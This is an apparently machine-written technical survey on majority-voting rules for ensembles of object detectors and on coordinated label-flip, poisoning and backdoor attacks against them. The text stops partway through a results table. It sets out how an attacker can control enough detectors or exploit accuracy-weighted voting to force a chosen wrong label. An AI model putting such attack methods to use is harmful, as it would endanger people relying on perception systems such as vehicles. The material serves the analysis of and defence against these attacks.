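# Majority voting and coordinated label flipping in ensembles of vision detectors

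## How several detectors are combined, and what label flipping means

An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image and assigns each one to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Every detector makes mistakes, so engineers often run several on the same image and merge their outputs by a fixed procedure. The group of detectors is called an ensemble, and the procedure is called the combining rule. The best-known combining rule is the majority vote, which gives each object the label that most detectors assign to it. This works well as long as the detectors make different mistakes, but if most of them assign an object the same wrong label, that label becomes the output. A coordinated label flip is an attack that causes this on purpose.

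### What a detector returns, and how it can be wrong

*Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* (Casado-García and Heras, 2020) represents a detection as a triple: a bounding box (the rectangle around the object), a class label and a confidence score. The score runs from 0 to 1, but it can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct, for example.

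Two detectors that find the same car will draw slightly different rectangles around it. To decide whether two boxes concern the same object, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(b₁, b₂) = area(b₁ ∩ b₂) / area(b₁ ∪ b₂)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and disjoint boxes an IoU of 0. The overlap required for two boxes to count as a match is a convention. If two square boxes, each 100 pixels wide, are offset sideways by s pixels, their IoU is (100 − s)/(100 + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of 33 pixels, and a threshold of 0.9 a shift of only 5. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, first look for boxes that overlap a real object by more than 90%, whereas the follow-up by Leiva, Ma and colleagues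 (2026), *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, accepts an IoU of 0.5.

Evaluators also use IoU to grade a detector. They compare its detections with the real objects that people have marked in a set of test images. For example, in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji et al. (2026) go through the detections in order of decreasing confidence and assign each one to a marked object if the IoU is at least 0.50. They take this protocol from the PASCAL VOC benchmark.

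Three kinds of error matter for voting. A miss occurs when the detector returns no box for a real object. A false alarm occurs when it returns a box where there is no object. A wrong-class error occurs when the box is in the right place but has the wrong label. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, has three further categories for badly placed and duplicate boxes, which matter little in what follows.

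Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found and labelled correctly. Suppose an image contains ten objects and a detector returns nine boxes. Six are correct, two sit on real objects but carry the wrong label, and one lies on empty road. Two objects have no box at all. There are then six true positives. There are three false positives, namely the false alarm and the two wrong labels. There are four false negatives, because the two mislabelled objects count as not found alongside the two misses. Precision is 6/9, or 0.67, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, equals

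F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 12/19 ≈ 0.63

A wrong label thus counts twice, once as a false positive and once as a false negative. If the detector in the example lost one of its six correct boxes, F1 would fall to 10/18, or 0.56. If it kept the box but gave it the wrong label, F1 would fall to 10/19, or 0.53. F1 therefore penalizes a missing box slightly less than a mislabeled one, which matters when deciding how a combining rule should handle doubtful cases. On a road, which error is worse depends on how the car responds to each, which F1 does not measure.

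Ordinary accuracy can't be computed for object detection because it requires a count of true negatives, the places where the detector rightly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of those. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give the usual substitute, TP/(TP + FP + FN), which is 6/13 or 0.46 in the example. This quantity always equals F1/(2 − F1), so reporting it alongside F1 adds no information.

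### Six combining rules on one image

Casado-García and Heras start by pooling the detections of all detectors in a single list, without regard to which detector produced which. They then group the boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.5 and carry the same class label. The size of a group decides its fate, under one of three rules for m detectors:

- affirmative: keep every group;
- consensus: keep groups with more than m/2 detections;
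- unanimous: keep only groups with m detections.

Finally they reduce each surviving group to one box. (Group size equals the number of agreeing detectors only if no detector contributes two boxes to the same group.)

Casado-García and Heras illustrate the rules with three detectors and a photograph of a person, a horse and a dog. Detector 1 finds the person and the horse, detector 2 the person and the dog, and detector 3 the person, the dog and a region with no recognisable object. The affirmative rule returns all four, the consensus rule the person and the dog, and the unanimous rule only the person. The affirmative rule therefore reduces misses but accumulates every detector's false alarms, while the unanimous rule reduces false alarms but misses more objects. The consensus rule falls between the two. The best rule depends on the errors the individual detectors tend to make, and Casado-García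 and Heras found cases in which the affirmative rule beat the consensus rule and others in which the unanimous rule did.

So far, the detectors have not disagreed about class. Suppose the photograph also contains a cow, which detector 1 labels "cow" with confidence 0.60 and detector 2 labels "horse" with confidence 0.85, while detector 3 returns no box. The grouping requires equal labels, so each box forms its own group. The affirmative rule returns both boxes, so the same animal is reported as both a cow and a horse. The consensus rule returns neither, although two of the three detectors found an animal there.

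A second family of rules selects one label from those the detectors give an object. Leiva, Ma and colleagues group all detections of the same object by overlap, regardless of class, and then count their labels in one of three ways.

A plurality vote counts only the detectors that returned a box for the object, and the most frequent label among them wins. If only one detector returned a box, its label wins.

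A quorum vote is a plurality vote held only when more than half of all detectors (at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 of N) have found the object. The detectors don't have to agree on what the object is.

In a strict vote, every detector gets one vote, and "no detection" is one of the options. If it gets the most votes, the rule returns nothing.

The table applies all six rules to the photograph, with the unrecognisable region taken to be a shadow that detector 3 labels "dog".

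| What is there | Detectors 1, 2, 3 | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous | Plurality | Quorum | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | person, person, person | person | person | person | person | person | person |
| Dog | none, dog, dog | dog | dog | nothing | dog | dog | dog |
| Horse | horse, none, none | horse | nothing | nothing | horse | nothing | nothing |
| Shadow | none, none, dog | dog | nothing | nothing | dog | nothing | nothing |
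| Cow | cow, horse, none | cow and horse | nothing | nothing | level | level | level |

All three votes are tied on the cow. Leiva, Ma and colleagues break such ties by choosing the label of the most confident detector. This labels the cow "horse", because 0.85 is the higher confidence score, against 0.60. Without the tie-break, a plurality vote returns no label and the cow counts as a miss. The strict vote has a three-way tie, but a detector that returned no box has no confidence score, so the tie-break applied literally gives "horse" there too.

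The tie-break is only as reliable as the comparison of scores between detectors. *Detect2Rank* (2014), an early study of combined detectors, noted that the scores of independently trained detectors are not necessarily compatible, and rescaled them before merging. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) cites the same problem in newer systems, where a badly calibrated detector can dominate the result through its confidence alone. For example, a detector that routinely returns a score of 0.95 will win nearly every tie, whether or not its label is correct.

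The rules differ little in the first two rows of the table, except that the unanimous rule is stricter. They differ more in the horse and shadow rows, where one detector returned a box and two returned nothing. The affirmative rule and the plurality vote keep the detection in both rows, which is right for the horse and wrong for the shadow, while the other four rules drop it. The rules therefore differ mainly in whether they treat a detector that found nothing as giving no information or as voting against the detection.

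Suppose that k of N detectors found an object and that c of them gave the leading label. Ties aside, the unanimous rule requires c = N, the consensus rule c > N/2, the strict vote c > N − k, the quorum vote k > N/2, and the plurality vote and the affirmative rule only k ≥ 1. Each condition implies the next, so the rules run from most to least demanding. Some adjacent rules differ very little. If four of seven detectors found the object and their labels split two, one and one, a quorum vote returns the label with two votes, while a strict vote returns nothing because three detectors had no box. With three or six detectors, however, quorum and strict votes can differ only when the leading label ties with another label or with the number of detectors that had no box.

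How to interpret a missing box depends on why it is missing, which none of the rules in the table can determine. The six detectors of Leiva, Ma and colleagues were each trained on images of one weather condition (rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves or clear air). If the detector trained on clear images returns nothing in a dust storm, that is weak evidence that the street is empty. But if six detectors suited to the conditions are run on an image of an unobstructed street and only one returns a box, that box is probably wrong.

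A result about "majority voting" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it, because papers define consensus and majority voting differently. Casado-García and Heras define consensus as agreement by more than half of the detectors, while Nagao and Machida restate it as "N/2 or more". The two definitions are equivalent when N is odd. With two detectors, however, "more than half" is the same as the unanimous rule, and "N/2 or more" is the same as the affirmative rule. "Majority vote" is even less precise. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues describe it as the most common class prediction across models, which doesn't specify how to count a missing detection.

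### Merging boxes

Another group of methods deals mainly with the bounding boxes. Non-maximum suppression, which most detectors already apply to their own output, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes all boxes that overlap it beyond a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It can delete the box of a real object that stands close to another, such as one of several horses in a race. A softer variant lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them.

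Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, cluster boxes by overlap and average each cluster into one box, giving more weight to more confident boxes. The new box's score is the cluster's mean confidence multiplied by the number of boxes in the cluster and divided by the number of detectors. If two of three detectors box the same object with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the combined score is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) gets the same result by entering a score of 0 for every detector without a box. Both methods are softer than a strict vote, because a missing detection lowers the score but does not by itself remove the object.

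Casado-García and Heras criticize box-merging methods for ignoring both the class of the objects and the number of detectors that found them. The criticism about the number of detectors applies to non-maximum suppression but not to weighted boxes fusion, which accounts for that number in its final rescaling step. The criticism about class is stronger, because the published steps of weighted boxes fusion match boxes by overlap and include no procedure for choosing between two labels. The method can therefore produce a better box without settling whether it contains a cow or a horse.

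### Two meanings of label flipping

"Label flipping" can refer to either of two attacks, which happen at different stages of a system's life and call for different defences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by stage, so the two attacks fall into different categories.

In the first meaning, the coordinated label flip, the attacker changes what trained detectors report while they are in use. Leiva, Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter predictions to defeat the combining rule but cannot retrain any detector. All three detectors found the person in the photograph. If the attacker makes detectors 1 and 2 report "horse" instead, that label wins the plurality, quorum and strict votes by two to one and satisfies the consensus rule. The affirmative rule returns both labels, and the unanimous rule returns nothing. An attacker who controlled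 only one detector could not relabel the person under any of the votes, but could make the unanimous rule drop the person. The horse is an easier target under a plurality vote because only detector 1 found it, so whoever controls detector 1 chooses the label.

An attacker can flip the labels of several detectors in two obvious ways. One is to compromise the detectors, or the data links between them and the program that combines their outputs, and rewrite labels at will. The hard part is breaking in, which gets harder as more detectors run on separate hardware. An attacker without such access can instead manipulate the scene, for example with a printed pattern on a vehicle, but the same physical change must then push several detectors towards the same wrong class. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that such manipulations can carry over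 from one model to another, though less reliably than attacks prepared during training. A simulation that writes false labels straight into the outputs corresponds to a compromised link, so it does not measure how hard it would be to cause the same flips by changing the scene.

In the second meaning, label-flip poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which a detector learns. Goldblum and colleagues define it as switching training labels without changing the data themselves. For example, a photograph of a truck stays the same, but its label now reads "bus". The image shows no strange artefacts, but a person who compares it with its label can see the error. Unlike test-time attacks, these attacks become possible when developers collect training data from anonymous sources on the web, accept contributions from outsiders, or use federated learning, in which many devices train a shared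 model on data that the central server never sees. A participant in federated learning controls all the labels on their own device, and several participants can collude.

Backdoor attacks connect label flipping in training data with label flipping in a detector's output. The attacker plants mislabelled training examples that contain a small visual trigger, and the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears in front of the camera. In the best-known demonstration, which Goldblum and colleagues recount, a small yellow sticker caused an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They add that one trigger can work on different models trained on the same poisoned dataset. Detectors with different architectures but a common source of training data could therefore all return the same wrong label for the same object. The combining rule would then receive the same wrong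 labels as in a coordinated label flip, even though nobody had tampered with the detectors after their release.

All six rules count how many detectors agree, regardless of why they agree. If three detectors with separate training data and different weaknesses all report a pedestrian, that is strong evidence of a pedestrian. If all three learned from the same poisoned dataset, or their outputs pass through the same compromised link, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single detector's report, and possibly weaker.

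## What theory says about votes with shared errors or colluding voters

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict. His argument applies to an ensemble if each detector is treated as a juror and its label for an object as a vote. Suppose that three detectors each label an object correctly 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent, so learning that one is wrong does not change the odds for the other two. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such detectors, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with seven, 96.7%.

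Condorcet's jury theorem generalizes this. If there are two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p > 1/2, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p < 1/2, it approaches 0. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens. For an odd number n of voters with p > 1/2, the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). The bound is very loose for small ensembles. For three detectors at 80% accuracy, it is 58%, while the true error is 10.4%. The bound also depends heavily on how far p is above one half. Using it to guarantee an error below one in a thousand takes 39 voters at 80% accuracy and about 1,400 at 55%.

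### Independent votes can still go wrong

An ensemble of detectors predicts whether each region of an image contains an object and what the object is. The theorem's condition can fail for either prediction.

On the yes-or-no question, voters are often much better at one answer than at the other. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, examined this case for large ensembles whose members do better than guessing. If objects and empty regions are equally common, the majority improves on its average member only if the members find at least 50% of the objects on average and raise false alarms in at most 50% of the empty regions. Detectors easily meet the false-alarm condition, but they can find fewer than half of the objects that are small or distant. If three independent detectors each find 40% of such objects, at least two of them find a given object only 35.2% of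 the time, and a majority of seven such detectors finds it 29.0% of the time. As the ensemble grows, the consensus rule reports fewer of these objects, and eventually almost none. A plurality vote avoids the problem because a single detector is enough. With three detectors that each raise a false alarm in 5% of empty regions, it keeps 78.4% of the objects but also lets through a false alarm in 14.3% of the empty regions.

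Detectors usually choose among more than two labels when they classify an object, so the right label can win with less than half of the votes. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, study the plurality vote because a rule that requires half of the votes often returns no decision in this setting. The plurality vote converges on the right label if voters choose that label more often than any single wrong one. A detector that is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong labels meets this condition. A detector that labels trucks correctly 45% of the time and calls them buses 50% of the time does not, although it is right more often. A large ensemble of such detectors would call nearly every truck a bus, even if their mistakes were fully independent.

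### Shared errors and the effective number of voters

Independence is rarely realistic. Zhu notes that classifiers trained on the same data to predict the same quantity usually have correlated errors, and the measurements taken up later in the report bear this out for detectors. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two detectors: 0 if they are independent, and 1 if they always fail on the same objects. For n detectors with the same accuracy p and the same ρ between every pair, the share of correct votes varies from object to object with variance

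p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent detectors, only the factor p(1 − p)/n remains. Aksu sets the two expressions equal to find how many independent voters would produce the same variance:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six detectors with ρ = 0.3 are worth 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.3, so adding any number of detectors of the same kind would add less than one independent voter. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

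The formula assumes that every pair of voters is equally correlated. Zhu also considers voters arranged in a chain, where correlation falls off quickly with distance. Correlation then slows convergence but does not prevent it. With 100 voters, the largest possible gain over a typical member was about 40 percentage points without correlation and a little over 20 when neighbours had a correlation of 0.8. Zhu calls the chain arrangement artificial and considers equal correlation more realistic for voters produced by the same procedure.

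*Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, by Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), illustrates the diminishing returns. They trained randomly configured neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines on 23 small datasets and merged their predictions by plurality. Individual classifiers had an average F1 of about 0.86. Combining five raised it to 0.889, but combining fifty raised it only to 0.907. Fifty classifiers of that quality with independent errors would have come close to a perfect score on most of the datasets. Correlated errors may not explain all of the shortfall, however, because the average includes a few hard datasets.

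### Cases that no number of voters can rescue

The effective number describes how widely the share of correct votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Two hypothetical ensembles show the difference. In both, each detector is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.3.

In the first ensemble, each detector is right 56% of the time in light rain, which affects 45% of scenes, and always right otherwise. In the second, each detector is right 20% of the time in thick fog, which affects 12% of scenes, and 88% of the time otherwise. Within a given kind of weather, the detectors err independently. With five detectors, the majority is right 82.3% of the time in the first ensemble and 87.7% in the second, compared with 94.2% for five independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time. As more detectors are added, the first ensemble's accuracy approaches 100%, because each detector is right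 more often than wrong even in rain. The second's approaches only 88%, because each detector is usually wrong in fog, so adding detectors there makes a wrong majority more likely.

Aksu proves the general version. Suppose a common factor, such as the weather, affects all voters, and they err independently once it is fixed. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error approaches the probability that the common factor pushes the typical voter's accuracy below one half. With more than two labels, the error approaches the share of cases in which some wrong label is more likely than the right one. Whether a larger ensemble helps therefore depends on how bad the worst conditions are, which the average correlation does not measure.

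Under a smoother model of the common factor, the floor is never zero. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter a hidden score that combines a shared normally distributed component with an individual one. The voter errs if the score crosses a cutoff. If the hidden scores have correlation r, an infinitely large majority of voters with accuracy p > 1/2 errs with probability

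Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the error falls from 20% for one voter to 13.9% for infinitely many. (The correlation between the hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors, so r and ρ are not interchangeable.)

Li and Hai estimated r from 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models on whether claims, solutions to mathematical problems, programs and answers were correct. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them gained almost nothing. These numbers do not transfer to vision, but detectors that share most of their training are probably closer to repeated samples from one model than to separate voters.

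### The best and worst patterns of dependence

Correlated detectors can do better than independent ones if they tend to make mistakes on different images. Cornelio and colleagues credit Kuncheva and colleagues with upper and lower limits on the accuracy of a majority vote among dependent classifiers. For three voters, these limits can be derived by counting.

Suppose that three detectors label the same ten objects and each gets six right, which makes 18 correct votes. A majority needs two correct votes per object, so it can be right on at most nine objects. This happens when each pair of detectors is right on a different set of three objects that the third detector gets wrong, and all three are wrong on the tenth object.

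The worst distribution gives four objects three correct votes each, one more than a majority requires, and the other six objects one correct vote each, one fewer than required. The majority is then right on only four of the ten objects, although each detector is still right on six. Individual accuracy of 60% is thus compatible with majority accuracy anywhere from 40% to 90%. If errors were independent, majority accuracy would be 64.8%.

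Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves a limit on how much shared errors can raise the majority's error rate in an ensemble of any size. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the voters must be wrong. Let Z be the share of voters who err on a given object. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Z is at least 1/2 is at most twice the average of Z. The majority therefore errs at most twice as often as its average member, however the errors depend on one another. With three voters, a wrong majority requires two wrong votes out of three, so the factor is 1.5, and an average error of 40% allows a majority error of 60%, as in the wasteful case above. The guarantee is weak, since picking one detector at random would give only the average error, which is lower than the bound. But it shows that dependence among ordinary errors cannot turn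 an ensemble of accurate detectors into a very bad one.

A second bound accounts for shared errors. It uses the share of objects on which both voters in a pair are wrong, averaged over all pairs, including each voter paired with itself. Seldin proves that the majority's error is at most four times this average. For six detectors that each err on 10% of objects, the bound that ignores shared errors is always 20%. If the six are identical, the pairwise bound is 40%, which is looser than the first bound. If they are independent, it is 10%, though the true error is below 2%. The pairwise bound is tighter here when two different detectors are both wrong on fewer than 4% of the objects on average.

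Anyone with a labelled test set can measure this quantity, but for object labels it counts two detectors as sharing an error even if their wrong labels differ, such as "bus" and "tram". In a plurality vote, two different wrong labels do much less harm than two votes for the same wrong label.

### How dependence changes the best threshold

Li and Hai analyse how many approvals a committee should require before it accepts a proposal. Their results also apply to choosing between the affirmative, consensus and unanimous rules when detectors vote on whether an object is present. If k detectors must report an object before the ensemble accepts it, the loss is the rate of missed objects plus κ times the rate of false alarms, where κ depends on how common empty regions are and how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss.

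Correlated errors weaken any advantage of the unanimous and affirmative rules. If three detectors each raise false alarms in 10% of empty regions, the unanimous rule cuts the rate to 0.1% when they err independently, but leaves it at 10% when they always err together. If each detector misses 20% of the objects, the affirmative rule cuts the miss rate to 0.8% when the misses are independent, but leaves it at 20% when they always coincide.

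Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the decision only for regions with exactly k reports, which the ensemble then rejects instead of accepting. This helps if exactly k reports are more likely in an empty region than around a real object, after weighting by κ. Normally each additional report makes an object more likely, so raising the threshold helps up to a single best value and not beyond it.

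When voters share errors, more votes can be weaker evidence. Li and Hai give an example with nine voters in which approval by all nine is weaker evidence than approval by eight. In a simplified version for detectors, suppose each of nine detectors independently finds a real object 75% of the time. In 5% of empty regions, a reflection makes all nine report an object, and in the rest each detector independently raises a false alarm 20% of the time. Exactly eight reports are then over 12,000 times as likely with an object as without one, because the reflection always produces nine. Nine reports are only 1.5 times as likely with an object, since they occur for 7.5% of real objects and about 5% of empty regions.

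This reversal occurs only if the detectors agree more strongly when they are wrong than when they are right. Real detectors also tend to succeed together, such as on large and well-lit objects, which makes unanimity more informative again. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations for good and bad proposals were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.60, although individual pairs of models differed. It is therefore worth testing whether a unanimous vote is suspect, but theory gives no reason to distrust unanimity in general.

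The practical gain from modelling dependence was modest. Li and Hai estimated the models' accuracies and correlations on half of the items and tested their choice of threshold on the other half. On their scale, simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Adding the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but accounted for less than a fifth of the total improvement.

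### Deliberate flips and the margin of the vote

All these results describe errors that arise by chance or from common conditions. Aeeneh and colleagues state that their independence assumption holds when voters neither collude nor copy from each other, and a coordinated label flip violates that condition. Because the attacker chooses the object, the detectors and the wrong label, an average error rate measured beforehand is a poor predictor of errors on the attacked object. The relevant quantity is instead the margin of the vote.

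Suppose the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b. If the attacker turns k of the leader's votes into votes for the runner-up, the leader keeps a − k and the runner-up has b + k. The runner-up wins when b + k > a − k, that is, when

k > (a − b)/2

If k equals (a − b)/2, the vote is tied. Each flip shrinks the margin by two because it moves a vote from the leader to the rival. Making a detector miss the object shrinks the margin by only one, so under a plurality vote an attacker who can only cause misses has to reach about twice as many detectors. Under a strict vote, flipping loses this advantage because a missing box counts as a vote for "no detection".

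Suppose six detectors choose among four classes ("truck", "bus", "car" and "tram") and all label a truck correctly. If an attacker flips three of the labels to "bus", the vote is tied 3–3, but if the attacker flips one each to "bus", "car" and "tram", "truck" still wins 3–1–1–1. If one of the three untouched detectors then misses the truck, the coordinated attack wins 3–2, while the scattered attack still loses 2–1–1–1. When no detector misses the truck, the attacker needs four flips to win if they all go to "bus", and five if they are spread as evenly as possible over the three wrong classes.

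The attack therefore depends heavily on coordination. If three detectors each picked one of the three wrong classes at random, the chance that all picked the same one would be only 1 in 9. With 20 classes in total, it would be 1 in 361. An experiment that flips labels at random tests a much weaker attacker than an experiment that assigns a common target.

Under the confidence tie-break, three flips are enough if one of the false labels has the highest score. An attacker who can change a detector's labels can presumably change its scores too, and so needs only an even split to win. An odd number of detectors prevents an even split between two labels when all of them vote, but a tie can still occur if one detector misses the object.

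The attacker's options depend on the combining rule. The table assumes that all six detectors would otherwise report the right label, and that the attacker fully controls some of them and can change their labels or scores or remove their boxes.

| Rule | Detectors needed to output a chosen wrong label | Detectors needed to remove the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1, alongside the right label | 6 |
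| Consensus | 4 | 3 |
| Unanimous | 6 | 1 |
| Plurality | 4, or 3 with the tie-break | 4, or 3 with the tie-break |
| Quorum | 4, or 3 with the tie-break | 3 |
| Strict | 4, or 3 with the tie-break | 4, or 3 with the tie-break |

No rule is hard to defeat in both columns, but the consensus rule has one advantage over a plurality vote. Under the consensus rule, a 3–3 split produces no output instead of a tie that the attacker can win.

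In practice, the untouched detectors also make mistakes, which help the attacker. Suppose each untouched detector independently finds and correctly labels 80% of objects and misses the rest, while every detector under the attacker's control reports the same wrong label. A plurality vote among six detectors then has the following outcomes.

| Detectors under attack | Right label leads | Tie | Wrong label leads |
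|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 99.3% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2 of 6 | 81.9% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 6 | 0% | 51.2% | 48.8% |

The vote is almost unaffected by one bad detector and copes fairly well with two, but with three it returns the right label only by winning a tie. In a very large ensemble of this kind, an attacker needs 44% of the detectors. That share drops to 37.5% if the untouched detectors' errors are all votes for the attacker's label instead of misses, and to 17% if their accuracy is also only 60%. An attacker therefore benefits from picking a class that detectors already confuse with the real one, because ordinary mistakes will supply some of the votes.

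### Where voting gives a proof

The margin rule also supports the strongest argument for voting. If a designer can limit how many votes an attack can change, they can use the margin to prove that the outcome is safe. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, applies this idea to poisoned training data.

The designer splits the training set into N separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so one poisoned example can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. With a votes for the leading label and b for the runner-up, the outcome cannot change if fewer than (a − b)/2 examples are poisoned.

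For example, suppose 50 models classify an image, and 34 vote for "truck", ten for "bus" and six for other labels. "Truck" leads by 24 votes, so 11 poisoned examples cannot change the result, wherever the attacker puts them and whatever they contain. Twelve could at most force a tie. The proof requires only the vote count and a training procedure that always produces the same model from the same data, with no assumptions about independence or the attacker's skill.

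To defend against label-flip poisoning, the rule that assigns examples to parts must ignore the labels. Otherwise, a changed label could move an example from one part to another and affect two models. An attacker who changes only labels leaves the images intact, so every model can learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, and use the labels only from its own part. This reduces the method's main drawback, which is that a model trained on one fiftieth of the labels is usually less accurate. Using more parts raises the number of votes an attacker has to change, but it also makes each vote less reliable, which shrinks the ensemble's margins.

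The guarantee is only that poisoning will not change the ensemble's predicted label, which may already have been wrong. Even when the vote of N models is unanimous, the guarantee holds only for fewer than N/2 poisoned examples, or at most 24 for 50 models, regardless of the dataset's size. It also fails if all the models start from the same pretrained network, since poison in that network's training data would reach every model.

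The proof assumes that changing one model changes only that model's vote, which may not hold for object detectors. A combining rule for detectors first has to group overlapping boxes, and a badly placed box from one poisoned detector could merge two groups or split one, which would change how the rule counts the other detectors' votes. A proof for an ensemble of detectors would also have to bound that effect. The guarantee also does not cover a coordinated label flip at test time, when the attacker can change several outputs without touching the training data.

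### Learning from the votes whom to trust

Another way to handle unreliable voters is to weight their votes unequally. With two possible labels and independent errors, the best weight for a voter of accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), so a detector with 95% accuracy gets 2.94 and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. These accuracies are hard to estimate when the true labels are unknown.

Dawid and Skene devised the classic solution in 1979 for doctors who assessed the same patients. Their method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority label for each case. It then estimates how often each voter reports each label when the provisional answer is, say, "truck", and uses these estimates to weight the votes and update the answers. The two steps repeat until the results settle. This works well if errors are independent, because accurate voters then agree with each other more often than inaccurate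 ones do, so a voter who often disagrees with the rest is probably wrong.

Truth discovery algorithms give each detector a weight based on how well it agrees with a set of provisional answers, then use those weights to update the answers. If four of six detectors collude and report the same false label on every object, the provisional answers are false from the start. The four get high weights for agreeing with those answers and the two honest detectors get low ones, so the next round produces the same false labels with more confidence. Aeeneh and colleagues describe these algorithms as majority voting with an amplifier. They make fewer errors than a plain majority vote when the majority is usually right, and more when it is usually wrong.

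An attacker may not need a majority when votes are weighted by estimated accuracy. Suppose the attacker controls two accurate detectors out of six and leaves their outputs alone on almost every object, so that both earn an estimated accuracy of 95%. The other four are right 70% of the time. If the two report "bus" for a truck and the other four report "truck", an unweighted vote gives the right answer by four to two. The weighted vote gives "bus" by 5.89 to 3.39, even though the estimated accuracies are correct.

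Testing detectors on objects with verified labels would expose those that are wrong most of the time. With 100 such objects, an engineer can estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about six percentage points. But the two detectors in the example would pass this test too, because the attacker interferes only with selected objects.

Refining the voting rule cannot remove this limit. Aksu proves that a decision based only on a body of evidence cannot be more accurate than the best possible decision from that evidence. If an attack on a truck produces exactly the outputs that the detectors would return for a real bus, every rule that uses only those outputs must treat the two scenes alike.

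Further progress requires information that the votes do not contain. Aksu shows how much an additional check contributes. If the check accepts 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the detectors' errors, passing it multiplies a label's odds of being correct by four. After a 3–3 tie between two equally likely labels, a label that passes has an 80% probability of being correct. If an attacker can make the check accept wrong labels as often as correct ones, the factor falls from four to one and the check adds no information.

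## Tests on unattacked images: what each voting rule gains and loses

Tests on unattacked images measure how many real objects each voting rule loses and how many false alarms it lets through.

### Everyday photographs

Casado-García and Heras compared their three rules in 2020 on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs of objects from 20 classes. They used five pretrained detectors and measured mean average precision (mAP). To compute mAP, an evaluator ranks a detector's boxes for each class by confidence, averages the precision over all levels of recall, and then takes the mean over the classes. The best single detector reached 69.78%. The table gives the scores as fractions, truncated to two decimals.

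| Ensemble | Best member | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five detectors | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Three strongest | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Three weakest | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The affirmative rule scored highest in all three ensembles. Casado-García and Heras explain that the detectors raised few false alarms but often missed objects that another detector found. Adding the two weaker detectors to the three strongest left the affirmative score unchanged but lowered the consensus score by three points and the unanimous score by ten, because more detectors had to find each object.

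On bottles, one detector scored 0.60 and the other four scored between 0.33 and 0.50. The consensus of all five scored 0.44, because a bottle that the best detector found counted only if two others also found it. The affirmative rule scored 0.64. Nagao and Machida criticize the consensus and unanimous rules for discarding objects that only a minority of detectors find, and the affirmative rule for ignoring conflicts between detectors.

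The choice of metric may have helped the affirmative rule. A false alarm does not reduce average precision if its confidence score is lower than that of every correct detection. But a car that brakes for every reported object would still brake for that false alarm, so a rule that wins on mAP may do worse in a system that acts on each detection.

### When a stricter rule pays off

Casado-García and Heras published exact counts for a second task, finding stomata (leaf pores) in 450 microscope images. They had only one detector, so they ran it on nine flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of each image and treated the nine outputs as votes. The precision and recall in the table are calculated from their counts.

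| Rule | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, no vote | 16,600 | 2,341 | 1,239 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
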